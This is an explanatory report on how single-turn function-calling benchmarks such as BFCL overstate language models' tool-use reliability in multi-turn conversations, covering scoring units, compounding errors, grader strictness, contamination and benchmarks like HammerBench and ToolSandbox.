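# Why single-turn function-calling benchmarks overstate how reliably language models use tools in real conversations

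## What is function calling, and how does a conversation change it?

On its own, a large language model can only write text. Function calling, or tool use, lets it look up a price, move a meeting or book a room by writing a structured request that other software carries out. That request is a function call, and the values in it, such as a city or a date, are its arguments. Customer-service bots, personal assistants and coding agents all depend on function calling. Developers usually measure how well a model does it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks.

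Many of these benchmarks are single-turn, meaning that one user message contains everything the model needs and a grader checks whether the model wrote the right call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the field's most widely used benchmarks, which grades calls by syntax-tree matching (comparing the parts of a call with accepted answers, without running it). The paper reports that the leading models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, dynamic decision-making and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems. Whether a high single-turn score overstates how well the same model will do in a real conversation depends partly on the model and partly on what one counts.

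### One call, step by step

*DICE-BENCH* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the call `book_hotel(Vienna, Austria, 07-27)` as an example. A model can get four parts of this call wrong: the function name, the city, the country and the date.

Before a conversation starts, a developer has to describe the function to the model. The description includes the function's name (`book_hotel`), a plain-language explanation of what it does, and a schema that lists its arguments, their types and which are required. `book_hotel` requires all three of its arguments. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, calls the plain-language explanation "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends writing at least three or four sentences per function, including when not to use it.

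The cycle itself has five steps, as OpenAI's *Function calling* sets them out:

1. The application sends the model the user's message, "Book me a hotel in Vienna, Austria, for 27 July", along with the descriptions of the available functions.
2. The model answers with a call: `book_hotel`, with Vienna, Austria and 07-27 as arguments.
3. The application reads the call and runs the booking code.
4. The application sends the result, say a confirmation number, back to the model together with everything that came before it.
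5. The model writes the reply that the user sees, or another call if the job needs one.

The model only writes the text of the call and has no direct contact with the hotel's booking system. The software that receives the call has a limited ability to tell whether it is a good one. OpenAI's strict mode guarantees that a call fits the schema, which rules out a missing date or an argument that the function does not have. It does not prevent a wrong date. If the model writes 07-28 instead of 07-27, the call still fits the schema and the hotel will confirm the booking.

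A reply can also contain several calls, or none. By default the model decides, although on many models a developer can force a call. Sometimes the only correct response is to make no call, because the user has left out something the function requires. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a user who asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place. The larger Claude Opus models are much more likely to reply with a question about the location. The smaller Sonnet models may do the same, but they may also fill in "New York, NY" and make the call. The software won't reject this guess, because the call is well-formed.

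### The same booking as a conversation

Jang and colleagues point out that most function-calling benchmarks put all the arguments into a single user utterance. People often spread them over several messages. Suppose a user first asks for a hotel in Salzburg, Austria, without giving a date. The model should ask which night and write no call. The user replies that it will have to be Vienna instead, and that the date depends on the trains. The model should still write no call. A third message gives the date, 27 July, and the model should now write `book_hotel(Vienna, Austria, 07-27)`.

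The final call is identical to the one in the single-request version, and a grader could compare it with the same reference answer. But to produce it, the model has to take the country from the user's first message, the city from the second and the date from the third. It also has to keep "Austria" while dropping "Salzburg", though both appeared in the same sentence. The model has no separate record of these details, so at each request it has to find the right version of each one in a transcript that keeps growing.

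The model can also fail in more ways in a conversation. It might invent a date after the first message and book Salzburg immediately. It might book Salzburg instead of Vienna at the end, or ask again for a country it already has. If it books Salzburg too early and then books Vienna correctly, the user will have two rooms, but a grader who checks only the last call will find no error.

### Steps, turns and parties

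Three properties of a task often run together in the literature, and the hotel keeps them apart.

A *multi-step* task needs several calls in sequence. "Find the cheapest hotel in Vienna for 27 July and book it" takes a search and then a booking, but the user speaks only once. In a *multi-turn* conversation, the user speaks more than once and later messages depend on earlier ones. The Salzburg-then-Vienna exchange has three turns but needs only one call if the model makes no mistakes. A *multi-party* conversation has two or more human speakers besides the model. For example, in a group chat of four friends, one might propose Salzburg, another prefer Vienna, a third know the date and the fourth tell the assistant to go ahead. A task can have any of these properties without the others.

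*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to use tools, divides a dialogue into turns and each turn into steps. A turn starts with the user's message and ends with the model's final reply, so it includes every call the model makes in between.

Other authors count turns differently, and the differences are large enough to mislead. Zhang and colleagues count the plain one-request booking as one turn with four steps: the request, the call, the hotel's response and the reply. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) also counts it as one turn, but with two steps, because it defines a step as a piece of new input plus the model's response to it. Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, count every user message, every reply and every use of a tool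 as a turn, so the same booking has at least three. Their largest set of generated conversations averages 21.79 turns by this count, but the simulated user must have spoken a good deal less often than that.

The developers' guides add to the confusion. OpenAI calls the five-step cycle between the application and the model a "multi-step conversation", even when the user has spoken only once. Anthropic has the application return a tool's result in a message with the role "user", so the log of a booking can contain two user messages when the person typed only one. Jang and colleagues use another unit, the "round", which is a full cycle that may include many utterances by several people.

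A benchmark described as having long interactions may contain no conversation. ToolBench, an early benchmark with more than 16,000 functions, can require a chain of calls, but it gives the model only one instruction. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) therefore lists it as a test where "tool steps are not user turns".

### What a score counts

A percentage on a benchmark is a percentage of something, and for tool use there are three obvious candidates.

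The smallest unit that can be scored is the call. Under exact match, `book_hotel(Vienna, Austria, 07-27)` is correct only if the function name and all three arguments match the reference. A benchmark can also score the turn, based on whether the model did what the user wanted in that message. If the request is incomplete, that may mean asking a good question. The largest unit is the whole conversation, which succeeds only if everything that mattered in it went right.

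Scores on these units are not comparable, because a larger unit is right only if every smaller unit in it is right. If each call is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* calls in a row are all right with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that gets 95% of its calls right would get ten in a row right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

| Share of single calls right | 3 calls all right | 10 calls all right | 20 calls all right |
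|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

In each row of this table, the tenth call is as likely to be right as the first. So if a model scores 95% on a benchmark of single calls and 60% on another of ten-call conversations, it may be just as accurate on each call in a conversation as it is on a single call. To complete 95% of ten-call conversations, the model would need to get about 99.5% of its calls right.

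The same multiplication applies within a single call. If a hotel booking has four parts to get right and mistakes on them are independent, a 95% score on bookings corresponds to about 98.7% on each part. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, and recommends merging functions that always run one after the other. One reason to follow this advice is that each change removes a factor from the product. The same arithmetic applies to pass^k, the chance that *k* separate attempts at one task all succeed.

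Real mistakes are not independent, though, and this can greatly change how many conversations succeed. Imagine 100 conversations of ten calls each, with 50 mistakes among the 1,000 calls. If every mistake falls in a different conversation, half the conversations contain a mistake. If the mistakes are concentrated in five conversations where every call fails, the other 95 have none. In both cases, 95% of calls are correct, so the share of conversations that succeed can't be calculated from the per-call rate alone.

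In the *ToolTurns* experiment, Gholami and colleagues ran nine models through 2,620 conversations of three requests each. The opening request deliberately leaves out details, one language model plays the user, and another judges whether each request was resolved. The most successful model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of requests but resolved all three in only 39.8% of conversations. If each request succeeded independently at 69.6%, all three would succeed in about 34% of conversations (0.696³), so the model's successes clustered somewhat within conversations. Gholami and colleagues suggest that some problems may be harder than others, or that a model that finds the right tool and context early tends to keep succeeding, and their totals are consistent with both explanations.

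A model can also recover from some failed calls. When a service is down, the application can return an error message instead of a result, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes how the model then tells the user about the problem. A call that lacks a required argument can fail with a visible error, which leaves room for another attempt. This mistake lowers the call score but need not ruin the conversation. Booking the room for the wrong night is harder to recover from because the call returns a confirmation number instead of an error.

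To show that conversation makes a model worse, a test has to give it the same task, such as a booking, once as a complete request and once with the details spread over several messages, and grade both the same way. A lower score on conversations is not enough by itself, because the tasks or the grading may also differ.

### Two ways to overstate

When people complain that single-turn benchmarks overstate reliability, they may mean either of two things.

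One complaint is that benchmark scores lead people to expect too many conversations to succeed. A 95% score on a leaderboard may accurately measure single calls, but it doesn't mean that 95 in 100 customers will get what they came for. When a conversation needs several correct calls, the model is less likely to get them all right than to get any one right, even if it handles each call as well as it did on the benchmark. If it also gets worse at making calls during a conversation, the success rate falls further.

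The other complaint is that single-turn scores rank models wrongly, so the model with the higher score is worse in conversation. Inflated scores can still help a company choose between two models if the ranking is right, but they don't show whether a model is reliable enough to take bookings unattended.

A single-turn benchmark can overstate how reliable models are and still rank them correctly. In *ToolTurns*, moving from single requests to whole conversations lowered the best model's score by 30 points but hardly changed the order of the nine models. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. The order changed far more when a model judge scored the same conversations for qualities such as consistency and efficiency, which had a correlation of only 0.23 with success on requests. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, came first on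 those qualities and second to last on requests resolved. Gholami and colleagues note that a model that makes few, coherent calls and writes a fluent answer can score well on these qualities whether or not the user got what they asked for.

The results that Cho and colleagues collect from earlier reports include a clear reversal between single-turn and multi-turn scores. On the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats xLAM-2-8b, a small open-weight model specialised in function calling, by 81.1 to 66.7 on the "live" set and by 88.6 to 84.4 on the "non-live" set. On the same leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, the small model wins by 69.3 to 60.9. The collection also includes results from τ²-bench, where the model serves a simulated customer over a whole conversation. There Sonnet leads by 70.0 to 35.2 on airline tasks and by 86.2 to 58.2 on retail tasks. Because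 the single-turn ranking matches one multi-turn test but not the other, these results don't settle whether the reversal on the Berkeley leaderboard comes from a fault in its single-turn tasks or in its multi-turn ones.

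## What do single-turn benchmarks measure, and what do high scores on them show?

Each item in a single-turn benchmark has a user's request, descriptions of one or more functions, and a reference answer. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an easy item from BFCL, the Berkeley leaderboard. The user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The model is given one function, `calculate_triangle_area`, which takes a base, a height and optionally a unit. To pass, it has to call that function with 10 and 5. The request contains both numbers, labelled with the same words as the arguments, and there is no other function to choose.

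### From APIBench to BFCL

This format dates from 2023, when APIBench and ToolBench appeared. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) credits APIBench with standardising the format. APIBench drew its functions from the documentation of real APIs, the interfaces that let one program use another.

BFCL grew out of Gorilla, the research project that had produced APIBench. Patil and colleagues say the field had no standard test before BFCL because it is hard to decide whether a call is valid and hard to collect varied real-world functions. To address the second problem, they combined expert-written material, labeled "non-live" in BFCL, with functions and requests contributed by users, labeled "live".

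The single-turn items that require a call fall into four categories. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, count them as follows:

| Category | What the model has to do | Expert-written | User-contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Call the only function on offer | 400 | 258 |
| Multiple | Pick the right function from several | 200 | 1,053 |
| Parallel | Make several independent calls for one request | 200 | 16 |
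| Parallel multiple | Pick functions and make several calls | 200 | 24 |

The categories vary widely in size. User-contributed "multiple" items make up 45% of the total, so they dominate any average over all 2,351 items. The user-contributed parallel categories together have only 40 items, so their scores reveal little about a model.

In a fifth category, irrelevance, none of the available functions can do what the user wants, and the model should make no call. Suppose the only function is `book_hotel` and the user asks which trains run from Vienna to Salzburg on 27 July. The request contains a city and a date that the model could use as arguments, but the user did not ask to book a hotel.

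Irrelevance is the easiest category to pass for the wrong reason. The grader only checks that the model made no call, so an unresponsive model can do well, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns. Something like this happened in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), where one round of extra training lowered a small model's score on expert-written calls by 57 points and raised its score on expert-written irrelevance items by 7. Greenstein and colleagues found the opposite failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, which they tested without any extra training. It got 50% of simple Python calls right but only 1.3% of irrelevance items, so it nearly always called something. An irrelevance score is informative only alongside the same model's score on items that need a call.

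### How the grader marks a call

BFCL grades these calls by syntax-tree matching. For the Vienna booking, the reference might accept "Vienna" as the city, "Austria" as the country and "07-27" as the date. BFCL keeps a list of accepted values for each argument, so whoever writes the item could also allow "Wien". The grader then works through the call:

1. It parses the model's text into a function name and a set of named arguments.
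2. It compares the function name with the reference.
3. It checks the names and types of the arguments, for instance that the date is text and not a number.
4. It looks for each value among the accepted ones.

The call `book_hotel(Vienna, Austria, 07-27)` passes every check. If the model writes `book_hotel(Vienna, Austria, 07-28)`, the function, argument names and types are correct, but the call fails without partial credit because "07-28" is not an accepted date. "27 July" would also fail if the item did not list it as an accepted value, so the score would count a harmless difference in format as heavily as a room booked for the wrong night.

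The grader never contacts a hotel. Patil and colleagues chose to inspect the structure of calls so that the benchmark could cover thousands of functions without running each one. As a result, it doesn't test what happens after the call. In Patel and colleagues' version of the test, each function returns the arguments it received, and they describe what they measure as "argument serialization accuracy, not end-to-end tool-use correctness". A high score shows that a model can turn a complete request into a well-formed call with the expected values, but it doesn't show what the model would do with the hotel's answer.

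### Recent scores

Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a system that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to get the call right. To train and test it, they ran eight models on BFCL. On a sample of 100 expert-written items, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.4 both scored 96%, and the lowest scorer, Qwen-3.5-9B, got 86%. Scores on 139 user-contributed items were lower and more spread out, from 63.3% for Kimi-K2.5 to 79.1% for GPT-5.3-chat. The checker used for these scores was somewhat more lenient than BFCL's own.

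Patel and colleagues tested 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 single-turn items. They compared calls written in JSON, the structured text format that models normally use, with calls written as short Python scripts. The table shows eight of the models, with margins of error of roughly four to five points.

| Model | Calls in JSON | Calls in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% |
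| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% |

GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, scores almost ten points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the newest, in the JSON column but 28 points lower in the Python column. GPT-4o did worse in Python because it wrote line breaks in a form that made its longer scripts crash. The requests and functions were the same in both columns, so GPT-5.6-Sol's higher score in Python suggests that much of its shortfall in JSON probably did not come from misunderstanding what users wanted. Each percentage measures how well a model performs in a particular format, so a company that uses a different format from the benchmark's can't assume that the models will rank the same way.

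Small models also score well on simple calls. The model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* got 95.5% of simple Python calls right before any extra training. That is about level with GPT-5.4's result on expert-written items, though the item mix and the checker differ. The same model scored 76.5% on user-contributed items and 21.9% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports similar results for a model from IBM's Granite family, with 87.0% on expert-written calls, 76.5% on user-contributed ones and 23.0% on multi-turn tasks. Multi-turn scores are much lower partly because a task counts as a success only if every turn passes. A buyer who saw only the results on simple calls would have little reason to choose a large model over a small one.

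The results fit the conclusion Patil and colleagues drew from BFCL, that leading models excel at single-turn calls. In a summary for lay readers, they add that models still stumble when they must "decide when not to act". This weakness can show up in a single turn, but the scores above for the larger models don't measure it, because neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues included irrelevance items.

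### What the tests are good for

Single-turn tests are cheap to run. Running GPT-5.4 on all 2,351 items would cost less than six dollars at the average costs Agarwal and colleagues recorded. One turn from BFCL's multi-turn tasks cost 51 cents with the same model, nearly 300 times as much as an expert-written single-turn item. That ratio is inflated because the researchers' set-up kept most models calling functions until they hit a limit of 21 calls. Kimi-K2.5 probably gives a fairer comparison, because it was able to stop when it had finished. For that model, a turn cost about 21 times as much as a single-turn item.

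The grading is also repeatable. Syntax-tree matching always grades the same call the same way, and *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, partly for this reason. By contrast, when Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark with a model judge, 23 times on an unchanged set-up, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread came from the model under test, and no grader can remove that part. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their own test 20 times with an older group of models, between 10% and 22% of each model's results changed at least once.

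Because each category isolates one skill, developers can see which skills got worse after a change to a model. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, training on a cleaned-up set of examples left the score on simple Python calls about the same and raised the multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%. But it lowered the score on expert-written irrelevance items from 88.8% to 75.0%, which means the model had become more likely to call functions when it shouldn't. A single average would have hidden this.

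Function-calling tests can even detect faults in the software that hosts a model. Many companies host the same open-weight models, and some configure the software badly. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 such services with correctly configured copies of the same models. Two of the five services offering Muse Spark Open returned values such as booking IDs as numbers where the function required text. They scored 49.9% and 50.7% on the tool-calling test, against 59.1% for the correctly configured copy, but stayed within two points of it on reasoning and on recall from long documents. Three services hosting another model, GLM-5.3, lost about six points because they dropped arguments, corrupted argument names or sent structured data as plain text.

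The tool-calling test in that index uses 500 tasks selected from BFCL, not all of them single-turn. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, it mixes simple, multiple, parallel, multi-turn and irrelevance tasks, gives extra weight to the multi-turn and parallel ones, and leaves out some categories that no longer separate models. Because of this selection and weighting, even the reference copies score below 60%. The booking-ID fault broke many of the multi-turn tasks, so the gap of eight or nine points is not a single-turn result. But a single-turn item with an ID in it should expose the same fault, because syntax-tree matching checks types, and it would cost a fraction of a cent to run.

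### Correct calls that fail

Agarwal and colleagues graded GPT-5.3-chat's answers to the 2,351 single-turn items with both BFCL's checker and a less strict one of their own. The model scored 84.1% with BFCL's checker and 86.7% with theirs. Their checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's had rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's had accepted.

Across the five datasets Agarwal and colleagues examined, most of the wrongly rejected calls differed from the reference in ways that would not matter to a user. One model searched for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", and failed because the reference listed them in the opposite order. Another call left out a page number whose documented default was the value the reference required. A third gave a date as "15 June" where the reference had "15th June". The forgiving checker could also accept incorrect calls, because it allows some longer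 phrases to differ if another language model rates them as similar enough. Agarwal and colleagues tested the checker and reviewed a random sample by hand, but the 2.6 points are still an estimate of BFCL's strictness.

The penalty is small only on BFCL's own items. On xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 single-turn requests from Salesforce, BFCL's checker passed 17.4% of GPT-5.3-chat's calls, while the forgiving checker passed 82.3%. Much of the difference comes from technicalities, such as a standard data type that BFCL's checker rejects because it doesn't recognise it. A company that wrote its own test items but used BFCL's checker could badly underrate a model without noticing.

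A reference answer can also be wrong or ambiguous, which is harder to detect. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, every expert-written item was solved by at least one of the eight models, but 5.8% of the user-contributed items, or about eight, were solved by none. These items may be difficult, or their reference answers may be ones that no sensible reader of the request would arrive at. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 200 BFCL tasks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40 (20%). However, the paper's breakdown of the failures covers only multi-turn tasks, so 20% is not an error rate for single-turn items.

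### Scores that are too high

BFCL's questions and answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training or may find them on the web during a test. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) classes both BFCL and ToolBench as open to such contamination. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have inflated their results, since BFCL came out before the August 2025 training cutoff for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

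Maekawa and colleagues' remedy, FuncBenchGen, creates new functions each time the test runs. The functions have invented names such as `func_yep` and pass around random three-digit numbers, so memorised answers are useless. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of the tasks that needed five functions and 15% of those that needed twenty. These tasks require the model to work out a chain of dependent calls, which is much harder than booking one hotel, so the gap between these figures and BFCL scores doesn't measure the effect of contamination. To measure that effect, someone would have to write new items of the same kind and difficulty as BFCL's and compare the scores, which neither paper does. Strict matching lowered GPT-5.3-chat's score by about 2.6 points, and contamination may have raised scores by less than that or by much more.

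There is better evidence that BFCL's requests are unusually uniform. Greenstein and colleagues measured markedly less variety of wording in 1,240 expert-written items than in requests they had generated to be diverse. They also suspect that test data in general relies on familiar values. A model may turn "Apple" into the stock symbol AAPL but fail on a little-known company.

They then tested two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had trained on two existing collections of function calls, on both BFCL and the more varied set. Overall scores fell from 77.8% to 46.8% for one copy and from 77.1% to 48.8% for the other. Wording can't be the whole cause, because the new set also offers wrong functions that closely resemble the right one and was graded by a model judge instead of syntax-tree matching. On requests that need just one call, where the two tests are most alike, scores fell less,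 from 78.3% to 65.9% and from 61.5% to 51.4%. If larger models also lose around ten points when people phrase things in their own way, uniform wording raises their scores by more than strict matching lowers them, but Greenstein and colleagues ran this experiment only on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Scores also dropped on requests where the model should make no call, from 95.4% to 40.5% for one copy and from 97.5% to 69.4% for the other. The new set includes requests that match an available function but leave out information it needs, such as a request to book a flight from Paris tomorrow that doesn't give a destination.

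## Which demands of conversation do single-turn tests leave out?

A model given the Paris request should ask where the user wants to go. When a request is complete, the model has no reason to ask. Conversations also make several other demands that a complete request doesn't, and the table shows how a model could fail to meet each of them while helping someone with a hotel in Vienna.

| What the model has to do | What failure looks like | Can one message test it? |
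|---|---|---|
| Notice a missing detail and ask for it | The user gives no date, and the model books for tonight | Yes, but not what the model does with the answer |
| Replace a value when the user changes it | The user switches from Salzburg to Vienna, and the model books Salzburg | Only if the correction is in the same message |
| Work out what "it" or "the second one" means | The user picks the second of three hotels, and the model books the first | Only if the message includes the list |
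| Choose between calling, asking, answering and declining | The user asks for the confirmation number, and the model books another room | In part |
| Keep track of what earlier calls changed | The model cancels a booking and later says that it still stands | No |
| Recognise that a needed function is missing | The user wants to cancel, and the model, which can only book, makes a new booking | Yes |

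Some conversations demand still more, such as getting permission before an irreversible action or, in a group chat, keeping track of who said what.

### Asking for a missing detail

People often give phone assistants little information. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for phone assistants, draws on anonymised user logs and the functions of popular apps. In those logs, 76% of requests had fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words). In *UserToolBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for personal assistants, 55% of turns give only part of the information the model needs, though that share is a design choice.

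In one HammerBench example, a user asks how many airline points they have. The assistant asks for the passenger's name and ID number, and the user gives only the name Bob. One model then looked up Bob's points with a made-up ID number, 123456789. If the user had given both details at the start, the model would only have had to copy them, and the test would not have shown that it invents ID numbers.

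HammerBench tests whether a model notices that information is missing, but not whether it asks a good question. Its prompt forbids questions and tells the model to write the call with blanks for whatever the user hasn't provided. An application can then find the blanks and ask about them. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model to leave blanks and another to ask its own questions. The copy that left blanks succeeded in 84% of 100 test conversations, compared with 68% for the copy that asked questions.

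The benchmark has 2,116 complete requests and 3,240 incomplete ones. GPT-4o scored 78.7% on the complete requests and 78.8% on the incomplete ones. Ministral-8B, a small model, scored 78.0% on the complete requests but only 32.2% on the incomplete ones. A test with only complete requests would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

Those models date from 2024, but newer models also differ widely. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares six models for use in an assistant that explains the output of healthcare AI systems. On 34 cases that lacked a required argument, the two best models were right 91% of the time and the worst 50%. All six followed the required format on essentially every case, so checking the format would not have revealed this difference.

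One version of BFCL's multi-turn tasks leaves out a detail so that the model has to ask for it. According to *Close the Loop* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 81.0% of the standard tasks and 58.0% of those with a missing detail, while Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 69.0% to 56.5%. Some of the drop may come from the grading, because BFCL's official score counts clarifying questions as failed turns (*CAREFUL-Bench*, 2026).

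### Following corrections and references

In another HammerBench conversation, a user who wants to change a waiting-list order for a train ticket says the train is G123, then apologises and corrects it to D789. One model entered D789 as the train number but put G123 in a different argument, so the call still included the train the user had ruled out. A complete request usually gives one value for each argument, so the model doesn't have to discard any.

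Wang and colleagues compared conversations that contain a correction with matching conversations that don't. They measured the progress rate, the share of a conversation's turns that a model gets right before its first mistake. Each cell of this table shows the rate for conversations without the complication, followed by the rate for conversations with it.

| Model | Correction before the call | Correction after the call | Detail found in another text |
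|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% → 68.7% | 68.5% → 56.5% | 74.4% → 66.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.7% → 72.5% | 72.0% → 63.9% | 76.6% → 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1% → 60.3% | 63.2% → 57.4% | 65.9% → 59.6% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 53.9% → 49.8% | 54.8% → 43.9% | 60.6% → 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5% → 38.0% | 42.8% → 35.0% | 47.8% → 43.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled corrections well before the function call, but lost 12 and 8 points, respectively, when the correction came afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat the task as complete once they make the call, then ignore what the user said earlier. In one example, a user got directions from People's Square in Shanghai to the airport and then named a different destination. The model requested a route to the new destination but left out the starting point.

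The progress rate probably exaggerates this loss. A correction after the call adds a turn, and a model that has already made a mistake gets no credit for that turn even if it handles the correction perfectly. A single-turn test can't include such a correction, because the model hasn't yet made a call for the user to correct. It could include a correction before the call, such as "a hotel in Salzburg, sorry, Vienna", but the two strongest models had little trouble with those.

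The last column covers details the user points to instead of stating, such as "the license plate number mentioned in my notepad". The model receives the text of the note and has to find the right detail in it. In one failure, a user wanted to share a taxi ride and said the time was in a Facebook message. The model found the time but also selected Facebook for sharing the ride.

Wang and colleagues describe these requests as containing pronouns. In 1,175 of HammerBench's single-turn items, a note accompanies the request, and GPT-4o got 56.2% of these items right. A phrase like "the second one" is different because its meaning depends on something earlier in the conversation, such as a list of hotels, which the model normally has only after an earlier call. HammerBench's scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models handle such references. Newer models may do much better on all of these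 tests than the 2024 models in the table.

### Choosing what to do at each turn

At every turn, a model has to decide whether to call a function. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out four options. The model should answer directly if the conversation or general knowledge is enough, and call a function if it needs one and has the arguments. It should ask the user for any essential information that is missing, and decline if the request would be impossible even with more detail.

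What the model should do can change with each message. If a user asks for a hotel in Vienna without giving a date, the model has to ask for the date before it calls `book_hotel`. If the user then asks for the confirmation number, the model can find it in the conversation without making another call. If the user asks it to move their flight, it has to decline, because `book_hotel` is its only function. When every test item is a complete request that a function can handle, a model loses no points for making a call after every message.

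*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice using 109 conversations in which human annotators played both the user and the assistant. The conversations have 313 user turns and use 86 APIs for tasks such as booking travel and managing meetings. Nearly every conversation had to include a particular complication, such as a user who changes goals, gives too little information or wants something that no function can do.

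The researchers tested the model at 663 assistant turns, each time giving it the conversation up to that point and looking at what it did next. Annotators labeled 331 of these turns as informing the user, 200 as calling a function, 110 as asking for information and 32 as rejecting the request. A few turns have more than one label or fit none of these.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose an action that matched the annotators' labels 73% of the time, the best result among ten models, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 51% of the time. A program that informed the user at every turn would have scored 50%. These figures may be too high, because a language model sorted the replies into categories, sometimes several for one reply, and a reply counted as right if any of its categories matched the labels. The models sometimes made calls when they should have asked or answered, and sometimes did the reverse.

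CONFETTI also grades the calls themselves. The best model in the original study, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored 40.9%. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned 313 of the benchmark's examples into speech, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 70.4% on them. Models have probably become much better at writing calls mid-conversation, although the two studies may not have scored calls exactly the same way. Laskar and colleagues kept only the examples that need a call, so their result doesn't show whether models have also improved at choosing when to make one.

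Newer models still seem to find the choice difficult. In the healthcare comparison, Kimi was right in all 23 cases that needed no function, but in only 65% of the cases with a missing argument. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* also describes a trade-off between the two leading models. One asks about ambiguous requests but misses some calls that it should make. The other acts on the most likely meaning, so it does better on requests that the assistant supports but worse on ambiguous ones.

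*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) sorts the mistakes of models, including Claude 4.1 Opus and OpenAI's o3, by type. For eight models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, invented, wrong or badly typed argument values made up only 18% to 27% of the mistakes. The rest included wrong refusals, redundant calls and stopping too early. Tests that check only whether the model copied the right values into a call would miss many of these other mistakes.

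### Keeping track of what has changed

Suppose a user wants to send a text message while their phone's cellular service is off. The assistant asks who the message is for and what it should say, looks up the number and tries to send the message, but gets a connection error. The assistant then has to turn the service on and try again. A grader that inspects calls without running them would accept the first attempt, because the call was written correctly.

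*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a benchmark with 34 functions and 1,032 scenarios. The functions cover contacts, messages, reminders, phone settings and other everyday tasks. Some work only after the model has changed a setting, and that setting may depend on another. For instance, the model has to turn off low battery mode before it can turn on cellular service. A language model plays the user and responds to the assistant.

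A model can complete most scenarios in several ways, so Lu and colleagues don't compare its calls with a fixed sequence. They list milestones, which are events that must occur, and minefields, which are events that must not. The text message has four milestones:

1. Cellular service is on.
2. The model has looked up the right contact.
3. After both of these, it calls the function that sends the message.
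4. The phone's database contains a message with the right number and roughly the right text.

The grader finds the event that best matches each milestone, in an order these dependencies allow, and scores each match from 0 to 1. The scenario's score is the average of these scores, but it drops to 0 if the model triggers a minefield.

Among the 2024 models, some large ones did worse than smaller ones in scenarios that depend on settings. GPT-4 scored 69.2, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6. GPT-4 tended to make several calls at once, even when one had to finish before the next could work. Single-turn tests can hide this tendency or even reward it, since BFCL's parallel items ask for several independent calls at once.

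Newer models have made little visible progress on ToolSandbox. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, ran 207 of its scenarios and counted a score above 0.55 as a success. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 72.4% of them and GPT-5.1 in 70.1%. *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory* (2025), which used a different simulated user, reports 61.9% for GPT-4o, 63.3% for GPT-4.1 and 64.7% for GPT-5.1. On τ²-bench, the same study reports 28.7% for GPT-4o and 84.2% for GPT-5.1. Either newer models had not learned what ToolSandbox tests, or something in its scenarios or grading holds scores down.

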